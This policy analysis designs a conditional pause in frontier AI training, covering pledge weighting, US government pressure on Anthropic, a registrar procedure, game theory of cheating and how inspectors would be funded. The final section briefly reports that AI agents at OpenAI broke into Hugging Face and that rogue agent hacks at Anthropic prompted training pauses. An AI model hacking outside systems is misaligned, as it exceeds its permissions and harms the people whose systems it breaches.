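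The exception is computing power that cloud companies use to run OpenAI's or Anthropic's models for their own customers. The developer may not control those chips, in which case it could not move them to research. Epoch AI includes them for Anthropic, which pays for them, and leaves them out for OpenAI, which does not. It estimates that including them or not could change either company's figure by 10–25%. The registrar should leave them out for both.

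Giving the weight to the user still lets the owner rent the chips to someone else. If Anthropic stopped training and gave up its leases, Amazon and Google would have a lot of spare capacity, and a developer outside the pause might rent it. A company's pledge should therefore get its normal weight only if the owners of the chips it rents promise not to supply them for frontier training elsewhere. The owners' promises would add no weight, since the registrar has already counted the chips.

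### What the US government might do

A host government can support a company's pledge, tolerate it or override it. The Trump administration's position on a pause by American companies is unclear. Basu writes that the White House accord of September 2026 formalised self-regulation as Washington's response to a run of AI safety failures. President Trump praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and his adviser David Sacks said they were "accepting responsibility" for safety. A government that wants companies to police themselves might tolerate a voluntary pause.

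On the same day, however, Trump vowed not to "stifle" the technology. Two weeks earlier, ABC News had listed pushback from the president and the White House's desire to keep its edge over China among the obstacles to a coordinated slowdown. The administration has accepted companies checking their models while they continue to train, but nobody yet knows how it would react if they stopped training.

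The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how the Pentagon may react when a company refuses a request. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts the facts. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and the terms for defence work always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude was not safe or reliable enough for either use.

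On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, his department would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department's contractors and from other agencies. Hegseth warned that the department might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats contradicted each other, since one implied that the company was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it.

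Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even if unrelated to the military. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, denied it due process and broken the law on supply chain risks. The court also said the department was free to choose another AI supplier.

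A week after the ruling, a Pentagon official said that Anthropic was still a designated risk (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*, 2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold a designation made under a different law. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Krumins and Ligon, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed several rulings that favoured the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

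The dispute concerned how the military could use a finished model, so it is only indirect evidence about a pause. Anthropic kept its two restrictions under heavy pressure, which is a reason to give company pledges some weight even when a government dislikes them. But Hegseth told the company that the department had many other suppliers, and other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the department's terms for unclassified work. A government that wanted to end a pause would need only one developer to resume. The district court's ruling might not help other developers much, since it rested largely on Anthropic's right to criticise the government. It is unclear whether a company that simply stopped training would have similar protection.

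### Powers to compel a company

The Defense Production Act is the more direct threat to a pause, because it can oblige a company to do work. This Korean War-era law has let the president put government orders at the front of a company's queue, require it to accept contracts, and allocate materials, services and facilities for national defence (Rozenshtein 2026, *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*).

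If the government demanded priority access to an existing model, that would not break the pause, since a paused company can still serve customers. An order to train a new model would break it, but the government's legal basis for such an order is weaker. Rozenshtein writes that the act does not clearly allow the government to demand a product that a company doesn't make. The regulations normally let a company reject such an order, though the Commerce Department can direct otherwise. The government could reply that the act's definition of services includes developing critical technology.

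Allocation may be the most troublesome power for a pause. The act covers "facilities", so a government might try to move a paused company's idle chips to a developer that was still training. Nobody appears to have proposed this, and the allocation power is largely untested in modern times. But it would let the government undo part of a pause without forcing any signatory to break its word. The chip owners' promises would offer little protection, because the government would be giving the order to the owners themselves.

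A company that received an order under the act would probably comply under protest and ask a court to suspend it, since refusal can be a crime. The government may only need to threaten an order. Rozenshtein points out that Hegseth did not have to win in court if the threat alone could change Anthropic's behaviour. It did not, and the administration apparently dropped the idea in favour of the ban, Lawfare reported. Most of the act's powers were due to expire on 30 September 2026 unless Congress renewed them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*, so the drafter has to check which are in force when the treaty opens for signature.

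### Chinese companies and the state

Chinese companies have less room to defy their government than Anthropic had. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin, after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in public. Ant then restructured its business under their supervision rather than suing them.

A pledge from Z.ai or another Chinese developer would mostly show what Beijing was prepared to allow. If a Chinese company signed and the authorities said nothing, they had plausibly approved, because the company would be unlikely to sign without asking. Silence from Washington is much weaker evidence of what the US government thinks. But a government that approved privately could also withdraw its approval privately, and the other participants might not find out until training had resumed.

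This is a reason to ask Beijing for a written endorsement, but not a good reason to give less weight to pledges from Chinese companies alone. The same rule should apply to every host government. China's government would be unlikely to join a treaty that named its companies as deserving less weight, and the Pentagon dispute makes it hard to argue that only Chinese companies face pressure from the state.

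### Full, partial or zero weight without consent

In the hypothetical example, U's government has not consented to the pause, but its companies A, B and C have pledged to stop. The table compares the results at different weights.

| Weight of each pledge | Current total | Points added if U ratifies | Highest possible total without U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 85 | 10 | 100 |
| One half | 55 | 40 | 65 |
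| Zero | 25 | 70 | 30 |

Giving the companies' pledges full weight lets the companies start a pause that binds V and the other states but not U. It also means that ratification by U's government would add only the 10 points of computing power held by companies that had not signed, although it would make the other 60 much more secure. A government looking for reasons to stay out could say that its industry had already done its part.

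Zero weight avoids these problems. It gives U's government the most credit for ratifying, and it matches how Hultman and colleagues treated non-binding promises. But, like a clause that only records pledges, it gives companies no credit when they are ready before their government.

In this example, giving developers' pledges half weight has the same effect as giving them none, because the pause still could not start without U's government. Even if every other country ratified and every developer in U pledged, the total would be only 30 + 35 = 65, which is below the threshold. The pause could start without U's government only if the weight were at least 0.72. Drafters should do this calculation before choosing a weight, since one that looks generous to companies may still give the largest country a veto.

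Partial weight makes more difference when the country that has not ratified is small. Suppose U has ratified, along with other states worth 5 points. V's government has not, but all of V's companies have pledged. The total is 75 at zero weight, 82.5 at half weight and 90 at full weight. Half weight is enough to start a pause, which would rest mainly on the law of the largest country. If V's companies broke their pledges, coverage would still be 75.

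Half weight is therefore the best default for pledges from companies whose host government has said nothing. It lets these pledges close a small gap to the threshold, but not replace a pledge from the state with most of the computing power. If the host government endorses a company's pledge in writing, on the terms set out earlier, the pledge should count in full.

The weight should fall to zero if the government orders the company to resume, moves its chips to another developer or pays for a replacement. Hostile remarks should not be enough, because a president could then cancel 60 points of pledges with a social media post. Anthropic has also shown that a company can hear worse from its government and still refuse its demands.

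## Working out which pledges are live when each depends on the others

A pledge should add its weight to the count only if it would make a company stop. However much computing power a company uses, a promise to stop if its rivals do doesn't oblige it to stop while one of them holds out. A conditional pledge is live if the other pledges in the count meet its conditions. The registrar has to find the live pledges before adding up their weights, which is difficult because whether one pledge is live depends on which others are.

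### Crossing out pledges whose conditions fail

The registrar can begin by assuming that every signatory will pause, then cross out any whose conditions fail even on that assumption. Removing them may make other signatories' conditions fail, so the registrar checks those who remain and repeats the process until all the remaining signatories' conditions hold. Their pledges are live.

Suppose three companies and two governments have signed, and the companies are based outside both countries:

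- A will pause if B and C do.
- B will pause if any two other companies do.
- C will pause if A, B and government V do.
- Government U will make its developers pause if V does the same.
- Government V will make its developers pause if U does the same.

With all five on the list, every condition holds, so all five pledges are live. Then V withdraws.

| Check | Still on the list | Crossed out | Reason |
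|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C, U | C and U | Both need V |
| 2 | A, B | A and B | A needs C; B needs two other companies and has only one |
| 3 | Nobody | – | – |

Neither the three companies nor the government has to stop, and the three company pledges should add nothing to the total. A registrar who counted signatures would still report all four.

U could also have ended the pause by withdrawing, even though no company's pledge mentions it. Without U, V drops out, then C, then A and B. The registrar should therefore repeat the procedure with each signatory removed in turn and publish the results. In this case, if any one company withdraws, the other two drop out but the governments' commitments remain in force. If either government withdraws, all the other signatories drop out.

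A condition that asks for a number of companies, like B's, can survive a withdrawal that defeats a condition naming one company, like A's. Suppose companies D and E also sign, using the same wording as B. When V withdraws, C and then A still drop out, but B, D and E stay live because each can still count two other companies. A company may still have a good reason to name a rival if that rival is the one most likely to overtake it.

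### Why the procedure finds the largest group

The procedure's one assumption is that an extra participant never makes anyone's condition fail. If a group of signatories could pause together, with each member's condition satisfied by the rest, the registrar will never cross any of them out. They all start on the list, and one of them would have to be crossed out first. At that point the others would still be on the list, so that member's condition would hold, whoever else is listed.

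The final list therefore contains every group that could pause together. The conditions of everyone on the list are also met, so the list is itself the largest such group. The final list is the same whatever the order of crossing out.

*Provision of Public Goods via Unilateral but Mutually Conditional Commitments* (2025) proves a more general version, in which participants can contribute different amounts. It suggests that a central institution, similar to a stock exchange, could collect the commitments and announce what each participant owes. It also reconstructs the deal that seven governments made at the 1978 G7 summit in Bonn, where the records show 22 separate demands. Eight commitments would have produced the same package:

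- The United States would reduce oil imports and free its oil price if France cut tariffs.
- France would cut tariffs if Germany increased its growth.
- Germany would increase its growth if Britain cut tariffs.
- Britain would cut tariffs if Japan increased its growth and reduced its trade surplus.
- Japan would increase its growth if Canada did.
- Canada would increase its growth if the United States acted on both oil and inflation.
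- The United States would act on inflation, and Japan on its trade surplus, whatever anyone else did.

The conditions form a loop, and if one government had backed out, only the two unconditional promises would have remained. Separate promises could have expressed this deal, but the leaders negotiated it as a package, so we don't know whether separate promises would have produced it. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) makes a similar theoretical point, that a set of one-sided conditional commitments can be equivalent to a single joint one.

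The procedure can break down if extra participation makes a condition fail. Suppose X will pause if Y does, but Y will pause unless X does. If both pause, Y may resume. That lets X resume, which obliges Y to pause again, so no list of live pledges satisfies both conditions. Few companies would write such a condition on purpose, but an expiry clause could have the same effect. If A's pledge ends once A's government has ratified the treaty, a registrar applying this literally would remove A from the list just as its duty to stop became firmer, and might then remove rivals whose pledges depended on A. Each condition should therefore depend on whether a company is bound to stop, by its pledge or by law.

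### When everyone waits for someone else to stop

The registrar starts by assuming that everyone has paused, but the companies start out with everyone training. Suppose all five signatories in the example keep their pledges, but A waits for B and C to stop, B waits for the other companies, C waits for A, B and V, and the two governments wait for each other. Then nobody pauses, even though nobody has broken a pledge. The same five pledges are therefore consistent with nobody pausing as well as with everyone pausing.

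The companies have some reason to wait. The Anthropic Institute's June essay says that one lab could pause immediately, but that this would mainly change which lab is ahead. Endorsing a slowdown is much easier than pausing. In September the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz. Less than two months later, Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as the year before, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026). This did not break a promise, because Amodei's plan made any slowdown depend on coordination with other companies.

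A company can still take a small step first. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic had delayed some training. But one company's delay cannot trigger a pause elsewhere, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind both ask for much more than a pause by one rival.

As in the model pledge, no company has to stop first, because the conditions refer to signatures and the pause has a common start date. The registrar applies the procedure while everyone is still training, and tells each signatory whose pledge is live when to stop. The registrar's independence matters because A would otherwise have to trust B's reading of C's pledge. The signatories also have to agree in advance that the registrar will choose the largest consistent group, since an outcome in which no one pauses would also be consistent.

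Nobody can prove before the start date that a rival has stopped, so the treaty could split the verification requirement in two. Inspectors would have to be in place at every live signatory before the start date, and then confirm within, say, 14 days after it that training has stopped. The registrar would cross out any company that failed and repeat the procedure. In the five-party example, A's failure would also release B and C.

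Anthropic could probably accept this arrangement. Its June condition is that others have stopped, but the same essay describes labs "agreeing to stop under the same conditions", and Fudan University summarises the proposal as a synchronized suspension across frontier laboratories in several countries.

### Applying the procedure to the companies' own conditions

None of the companies' 2026 statements passed the admission test. If the registrar took them at face value anyway, the list would start with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, the only companies that have said anything resembling a conditional promise to pause. Anthropic's June condition covers other developers "at or near the frontier", which on any sensible reading includes OpenAI, and OpenAI has not promised to pause. Google DeepMind's condition requires every other company and every country to do the same. Neither condition is met,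 so the registrar would cross both names off at the first check.

Even if OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI all adopted Anthropic's June wording, Google DeepMind's pledge would not be live, because its condition includes every country. The other four pledges don't mention every country, but they depend on Google DeepMind, which is plainly at the frontier, so they would not be live either.

So no group of companies can meet these conditions, as written, on its own. The easiest fix would be for Google DeepMind to replace "every country" with something narrower.

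If Google DeepMind adopted the June wording as well, the result would depend on what "near" means. It could be defined by how many months a developer trails the leaders. A comment on *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a 2026 proposal for a pledge by individual researchers, estimated that developers such as Meta and xAI were two to five months behind. Epoch AI estimated that Z.ai was six to seven months behind, though that estimate covers only cyber capabilities. The table uses these rough figures and treats OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as level with one another.

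| "Near" means within | Developers whose pause is required | Live if only the three leaders sign | Live if all five US developers sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind | All three | All five |
| Six months | Those three, Meta, SpaceXAI | Nobody | All five |
| Eight months | Those five, Z.ai | Nobody | Nobody |

The five signatures produce a pause by every leading US developer if the cut-off is six months, but no pause if it is eight. A short cut-off makes the pause easier to start but leaves out developers who could soon catch up. DeepSeek could also change the table, since according to the comment nobody had yet evaluated its newest model.

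What "China" means in Amodei's December condition matters as much. A group of companies could start a pause by themselves if signatures from Chinese developers satisfy the condition, but not if it requires the Chinese government to take part. Signatures also can't supply the verification systems that the June condition requires.

The pause agreement should list the developers and governments whose participation each condition requires, and specify when and how the list will change, so that the registrar doesn't have to settle these questions after the companies have signed. Anthropic and Google DeepMind would then have to say before signing whether a refusal by Meta or the Chinese government would release them from their pledges.

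### Offering to slow down as well as to stop

In its June statement, Anthropic offers either to slow down or to pause, and a pledge could set separate conditions for each. Suppose X and Y will each pause if both other companies pause, and will each slow down if both others at least slow down. Z refuses to pause, but will slow down if X and Y do. The registrar first assumes that every company does the most it has offered. X and Y's condition for pausing fails because Z won't pause, so the registrar moves them down to slowing. The conditions for slowing then hold for all three companies, so they all slow down.

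If X and Y had offered only to pause, Z's refusal would have released everyone. The slowdown wouldn't count toward the threshold for a pause, and the agreement would need to define the slowdown in measurable terms, such as a cap on training computation. But it would let companies that favour pacing but oppose stopping take part.

*Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (Heitzig, Oechssler and colleagues, 2023) proposes this kind of graded pledge for countries. Each country would pass a law stating how much it will cut emissions for each level of effort by the others, and countries would be bound to the largest set of cuts consistent with all the laws. The idea comes from an interstate compact in which American states commit to electing the president by national popular vote once enough states have joined.

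In their example, country A offers to match every two billion tonnes of carbon cut worldwide with at least one billion of its own, up to ten billion a year. B, C and D each offer eight billion if the world total reaches 30 billion. The four offers add up to 34 billion, so all of them become binding without a treaty. But if D repealed its law, the total would fall to 26 billion, B's and C's offers would lapse, and A would have nothing left to match.

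Heitzig and colleagues tested the idea with simulated countries that learned by trial and error. In a simple two-country game, the learners achieved only about half the possible gain from cooperation, although the best outcome was easy to calculate. In a more detailed climate and economic model, the results were "promising but mixed and somewhat inconclusive". Heitzig and colleagues suspect that the competition's learning software was at fault. The simulations also assumed that every country complied, an assumption that a registrar of AI pledges cannot make.

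### What happened when people made conditional offers

People did better than the simulated countries. *Conditional vs. Voluntary Contribution Mechanism* (Reischmann, 2015) reports an experiment with 195 participants, mostly students, at Heidelberg University. They played in groups of five for 20 rounds. In each round, a player received 10 points and could either keep them or put them all into a group project. Each contribution gave every member of the group 6 points. A player who contributed therefore ended the round with 4 points fewer than if they had kept their points, but if all five contributed, each ended with 30 points, compared with 10 if nobody did.

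In some groups, players could only choose whether to contribute. In the others, each player chose a number from 0 to 5, meaning "I will contribute if at least this many others do". Zero was an unconditional promise, and 5 was a refusal because there were only four other players. A computer then found the largest set of players who could all contribute with their conditions met, which is the registrar's procedure with simpler conditions. For example, if three players chose 2 and the other two chose 5, the three contributed, but if the three had chosen 3, nobody would have contributed.

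| Average contribution rate, second half of the game | Conditional offers | Simple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone could gain, and knew it | 93% | 60% |
| Some players might gain nothing, and kept this private | 81% | 53% |

The lower row covers only the players who could gain. That version is closer to the AI industry, where companies disagree about the benefits of a pause and don't know each other's real views.

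In the early rounds, contribution rates were similar with and without conditional offers. They later fell in the groups with a simple choice and held up or rose in the groups with conditional offers. AI companies may get only one serious attempt at a pause, so the registrar should hold trial rounds in which companies submit draft pledges, see which would be live and revise their terms before the pledges become binding.

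Conditional offers also failed near the end of the version with private information, when some players tried to free-ride on groups that had already coordinated and contributions in those groups collapsed completely. Reischmann thinks these players made a mistake, since they hurt themselves too. Their groups had the same weakness as A, B and C, because when each offer depends on every other contributor, one departure cancels them all.

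Reischmann and Oechssler (2018), in *The Binary Conditional Contribution Mechanism for public good provision in dynamic settings*, give a theory of why such groups settle on high contributions. They prove that if players keep making changes that don't hurt them immediately and can't leave them worse off later, every stable outcome is efficient, meaning that nobody can gain without someone else losing. Only about half of the students' offers were safe in that sense, but every group that settled on conditional offers reached an efficient outcome.

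Repetition also matters in Oechssler's (2026) *Solving Dilemma Games with Evolving Conditional Commitments*, because nobody contributing remains a stable outcome when people play only once. In his approach, each player makes two conditional statements, one to protect what the group has already achieved and another to propose something better. An AI company could do this by offering to keep slowing down if its rivals do, and to pause if they pause.

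Oechssler also reports that a later experiment succeeded with groups of up to 15, more than the number of frontier developers anyone proposes to include. A fundraiser for Ukraine used a variant in which each person promised to give some number of euros if at least that many people promised the same amount or more. It raised more than €60,000.

In the Heidelberg experiment, the computer collected the points as soon as the conditions were met, so no player could make an offer and then withhold the contribution. The results are good evidence that people can reach agreement through conditional offers, but the experiment did not test whether a company would stop training once the conditions of its pledge were met.

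### A pledge for individual researchers

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* applies the same idea to employees. Each signatory would promise to stop work on advancing AI capabilities for at least K months if at least N employees at each frontier lab signed. The proposal does not specify K or N. Its draft list has seven labs: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Signatories could take leave, walk out, or come to work and do only safety research.

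This requires much more of researchers than the employees' petition of July 2026 did. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune that many of the petition's signatories "don't want a pause".

Since every researcher would sign the same condition, either all the pledges are live or none are. Suppose N, the number of signatories required at each lab, is 50. If six labs have 200 signatories each and the seventh has 49, all 1,249 people keep working. The seventh lab could easily be Chinese because, according to the proposal, researchers in China would probably face closer government scrutiny and consequences beyond losing their jobs. In the United States, if foreign researchers on some work visas were fired, they would have 60 days to find a new sponsor.

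The proposal would protect people who sign early by keeping names secret until the condition is met and publishing only a tally for each lab, with the labs' names hidden. According to the proposal, there is probably no risk-free way to confirm where someone works without alerting the employer. A registrar could keep company pledges sealed in the same way, so that a board could sign without alarming its investors. But the registrar could not then publish a list of the pledges that fell short.

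Like the petition, the researchers' pledges could not count toward the threshold. But a walkout might still slow a company whose board had refused to sign, at least while the company needs its researchers. In the discussion below the proposal, its author agreed that researchers may be running out of time to have a major impact.

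## Whether a company-level trigger would hold without state enforcement

Once the registrar certifies that enough pledges are live, the companies have to stop training and stay stopped. With a company-level trigger, this could happen before any government has joined, so no regulator would be ready to punish a company that resumed. Courts might enforce the pledges as contracts, but if they didn't, the pause would depend on what each company expected to lose by cheating.

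### What a cheating company gains and loses

In the three-company game, A, B and C each get 6 points while all three are stopped. If A secretly resumes, it gets 7 and the others get 4 each. A's extra point represents its head start, which gives it a better model to sell later and to use in the meantime for research on the next one.

When B and C find out, their obvious reply is to resume as well, which takes everyone down to 3. This threat is weakened because B and C would get 4 each if both stayed stopped, more than they would get in a three-way race. Either might resume anyway, since it would get 5 if the other stayed stopped. But if A admitted the breach and offered to stop again, B and C might well accept, and if A expected them to, the threat would deter it less.

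A limited penalty would be easier to believe. All three could race for one month for every month that A had cheated, then stop again. A gains 1 point from a month of cheating and loses 3 from a month of racing, so cheating would leave it worse off.

A would keep whatever it had trained, so the agreement should make A delete the model or tell B and C what it learned. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives some theoretical support for sharing. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In practice, labs publish late and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Sharing only among the signatories would reduce foreign rivals' access, though competition law might restrict it.

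The model pledge makes a company that withdraws wait 90 days before it resumes training. If that rule applied after A cheated, B and C would have to stay paused for three months while A trained. The pledge should instead release them as soon as the registrar certifies a breach.

### When repeated dealings keep companies honest

Suppose the pause has no end date, and A values each month 1% less than the one before. Staying stopped is worth 6 + 5.94 + 5.88 and so on, which adds up to 600 points. If A cheats for one month and everyone races from then on, A gets 7 points and then about 297 more, for a total of about 304, so it does far better by staying stopped.

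In this simple version, even slow detection would be enough to keep A stopped. If A restarts and B and C take *L* months to notice, A gets 7 points a month until then and 3 a month afterwards. Let *δ* be the value A puts on next month relative to this one. A does at least as well by staying stopped if *δ*ᴸ ≥ ¼. When *δ* is 0.99, that holds for any delay up to about 137 months, or more than eleven years.

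That result isn't credible, because it assumes that B and C can always punish A later. In a race with a decisive prize, A might win before they get the chance. Suppose a month of secret training gives A some chance of a lead the others can't overcome, and that otherwise A is caught and everyone races. A then does better by cheating if its chance of getting that lead is above about 43% when winning is worth 1,000 points, or above about 11% when winning is worth 3,000.

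Frequent inspections help mainly by limiting how far A can get before B and C find out. A month of secret training is unlikely to win the race, but a year might. If A's leaders fear a catastrophe enough to value racing alone at only 5 points, they have no reason to cheat, and the inspectors only have to reassure B and C.

A fixed end date weakens the pause. In the last month of a 12-month pause, A risks little by resuming early, because B and C are about to resume anyway and so can't punish A by ending their own restraint. B and C can foresee this and may resume even earlier. A few weeks' head start may not be worth breaking a promise, but the signatories can avoid the problem by letting the pause continue until they vote to end it.

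### A model of three labs in a race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Texas A&M University economist Li Gan builds a quantitative model of the race between three AI labs. The model covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its computing power to use for capability research. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A lab that does more capability research finishes sooner and has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. But its speed also makes a catastrophe more likely, and a catastrophe would wipe out all three labs' stakes.

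| Case | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| One lab slows to 0.06% and its rivals respond | 35% at the rivals | – | 57% |

The common rule sets the research share that is best for the three labs together, which in this model means stopping almost all capability research. When one lab does this alone, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls 27% as much as it would under the common rule.

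Racing labs demand a larger safety gain in return for a delay than coordinated labs do. Let *N* be the number of labs, *r* the monthly loss from waiting, *κ* the effect of a head start on a lab's odds, and *π* the prize's share of everything at stake. A racing lab will accept another month of delay only if it lowers cumulative hazard (the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the whole period) by at least *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*. With three labs, *r* at 0.25%, *κ* at 0.075 and *π* at 0.5, this comes to 0.75% plus 7.5%, or about 8.3%. Under a common rule, the labs would accept the same delay for a reduction of only *r*, or 0.25%.

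The same formulas show how much a lab could gain by breaking a pause. Once all three labs had slowed to the common pace, a lab that secretly finished a month earlier would raise its expected payoff by about 2.75% and lose only about 0.08% to the extra risk. The other two would face the same extra risk with a lower chance of winning the prize. A six-month lead would raise a lab's chance of winning from a third to about 44%, and a one-year lead would raise it to 55%.

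Gan assumed most of the inputs. The 18 months, the 75% risk, the number of labs and the estimate that strict safety rules would cut the risk to 40% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. Gan also assumed the size of the prize, the growth of computing power and the share spent on safety. Most importantly, Gan set the racing labs' research share at 50% and then calculated how strong the contest must be to produce it, so the model can't show that a prize makes real labs hurry. With a starting risk of 25% instead of 75%, a common rule still cuts the risk, to 3.8%, but a racing lab's demand for safety falls from 33 times the common rule's to about 7 times.

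In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge to slow down would not hold. But each lab chooses its research share only once, so none can punish a rival that speeds up, and a company pause would rely on such punishment. Gan acknowledges that allowing strategies to change over time could alter the results. Gan also cites work by Fudenberg and Koh on two firms that can vary their speed. In that work, a high risk of disaster rules out perpetual racing, and hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain.

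The finding on the White House accord is more convincing because it doesn't depend on how rivals respond. The accord provides for safety audits but lets each lab set its own speed, so in the model it doesn't slow the race. It could still reduce risk if it led labs to do more safety research. If every lab raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, the risk would fall to about 54%, even though the labs would also put more computing power into capability research. A common rule with the same safety share would reduce the risk to 4.1%.

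### How soon anyone would notice

Embedded evaluators are the people most likely to catch a company breaking its pledge. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that they can watch models being trained, follow the decisions behind them and talk to employees. Checking a pause should be easier than their usual work of judging whether a model is safe, a question experts dispute, because they would mainly have to find out whether a large training run was under way.

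In October 2026, Anthropic gave this kind of access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. The team would probably hear about a run that research staff were discussing, but might miss one in a distant rented data centre. The registrar would therefore also need power and computing records from the owners of the chips.

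Anthropic can also control some of what METR publishes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the information could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on redacted material.

Redactions like these would do less harm in a pause, because B and C wouldn't need to see A's research. They would mainly need to know whether A had stopped, and the agreement should say that no company can redact or delay that answer. B and C would still have to trust an evaluator whose evidence they couldn't see, with their own positions at stake.

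Employees may notice a secret run before the evaluators do. Suppose 50 people know about it, and each has a 2% chance of reporting it in any month. If they decide independently, the chance that someone reports it is about 64% in the first month and 95% within three months. With only ten people, it is about 18% in the first month and 45% within three. These figures are invented, but they show that a report is less likely when fewer people know. If AI does more of the research, a company needs fewer people to run a secret project.

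Rivals also have less time to respond to cheating the longer a pause lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between two countries in which computing power keeps doubling every six months. Because of diminishing returns, research capacity doubles only once a year, but a secret project that starts after two years has four times the capacity it would have had at the beginning. A country six months behind would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier if its secret project began at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months if it began at month 24. A company that cheated late in a long pause would have the same advantage, unless the signatories had also agreed to limit new chips.

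The inspectors also need something to measure. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before later training teaches it particular skills. Developers would promise not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour better. Kaplan (2026) responded in December by publishing Anthropic's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan expressed interest in shared measures but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems.

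Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split words into more pieces than OpenAI's do, which makes each piece easier to predict and Anthropic's loss look lower. A company could also cheat by making a capable model score badly. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter "Z", which would presumably score badly on ordinary text. They think a loss limit would be worthwhile, but weaker than other ways to slow down. For a pause, inspectors would do better to count computing operations, as the model pledge does.

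### Who pays the inspectors

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) doubts that inspectors would achieve anything without government backing. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires them, and that this kind of monitoring fails without the threat of heavy fines.

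Karpf's second objection is about money. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the Anthropic employees beside them earn, Karpf expects them to apply for jobs there eventually. If they earn as much, the money will come from people with a stake in the company. Karpf prefers the comparison to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

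Anthropic seems aware that financial ties could compromise an evaluator. In October it said that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. But in September it had conceded that there was no settled system for funding independent evaluation. In the same post, it said that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. An evaluator that had put that much into a joint effort with Anthropic would find it awkward to accuse the company of cheating.

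Rosenbacke and colleagues come closest to replying to Karpf. They note that banking supervision began as an agreement among the banks and that statute later made it binding. They count a contract that gives an outsider the power to stop work as a step toward law. This answers the claim that voluntary supervision is useless, but it also supports Karpf's view that supervision eventually needs the state.

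A pause would also give competitors good reason to want tough inspectors, since B and C would lose heavily if A cheated. Enron's managers chose and paid Arthur Andersen, and its competitors had no say. In a pause, all the signatories could pay into a fund that the registrar would use to hire inspectors. The registrar could also rotate them between companies and bar them from working for any signatory for a few years afterwards. This would solve much of the problem of companies paying their own inspectors, but it wouldn't provide Karpf's heavy fines unless the companies also put up money that they would lose by cheating.

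### What companies gave up in 2026

Frontier companies stopped some work in 2026 without waiting for their rivals. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development after its agents broke into Hugging Face, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Anthropic then paused training of some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

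No incident prompted Anthropic's next delay. In November, Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. According to Nolan, Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. The company might extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

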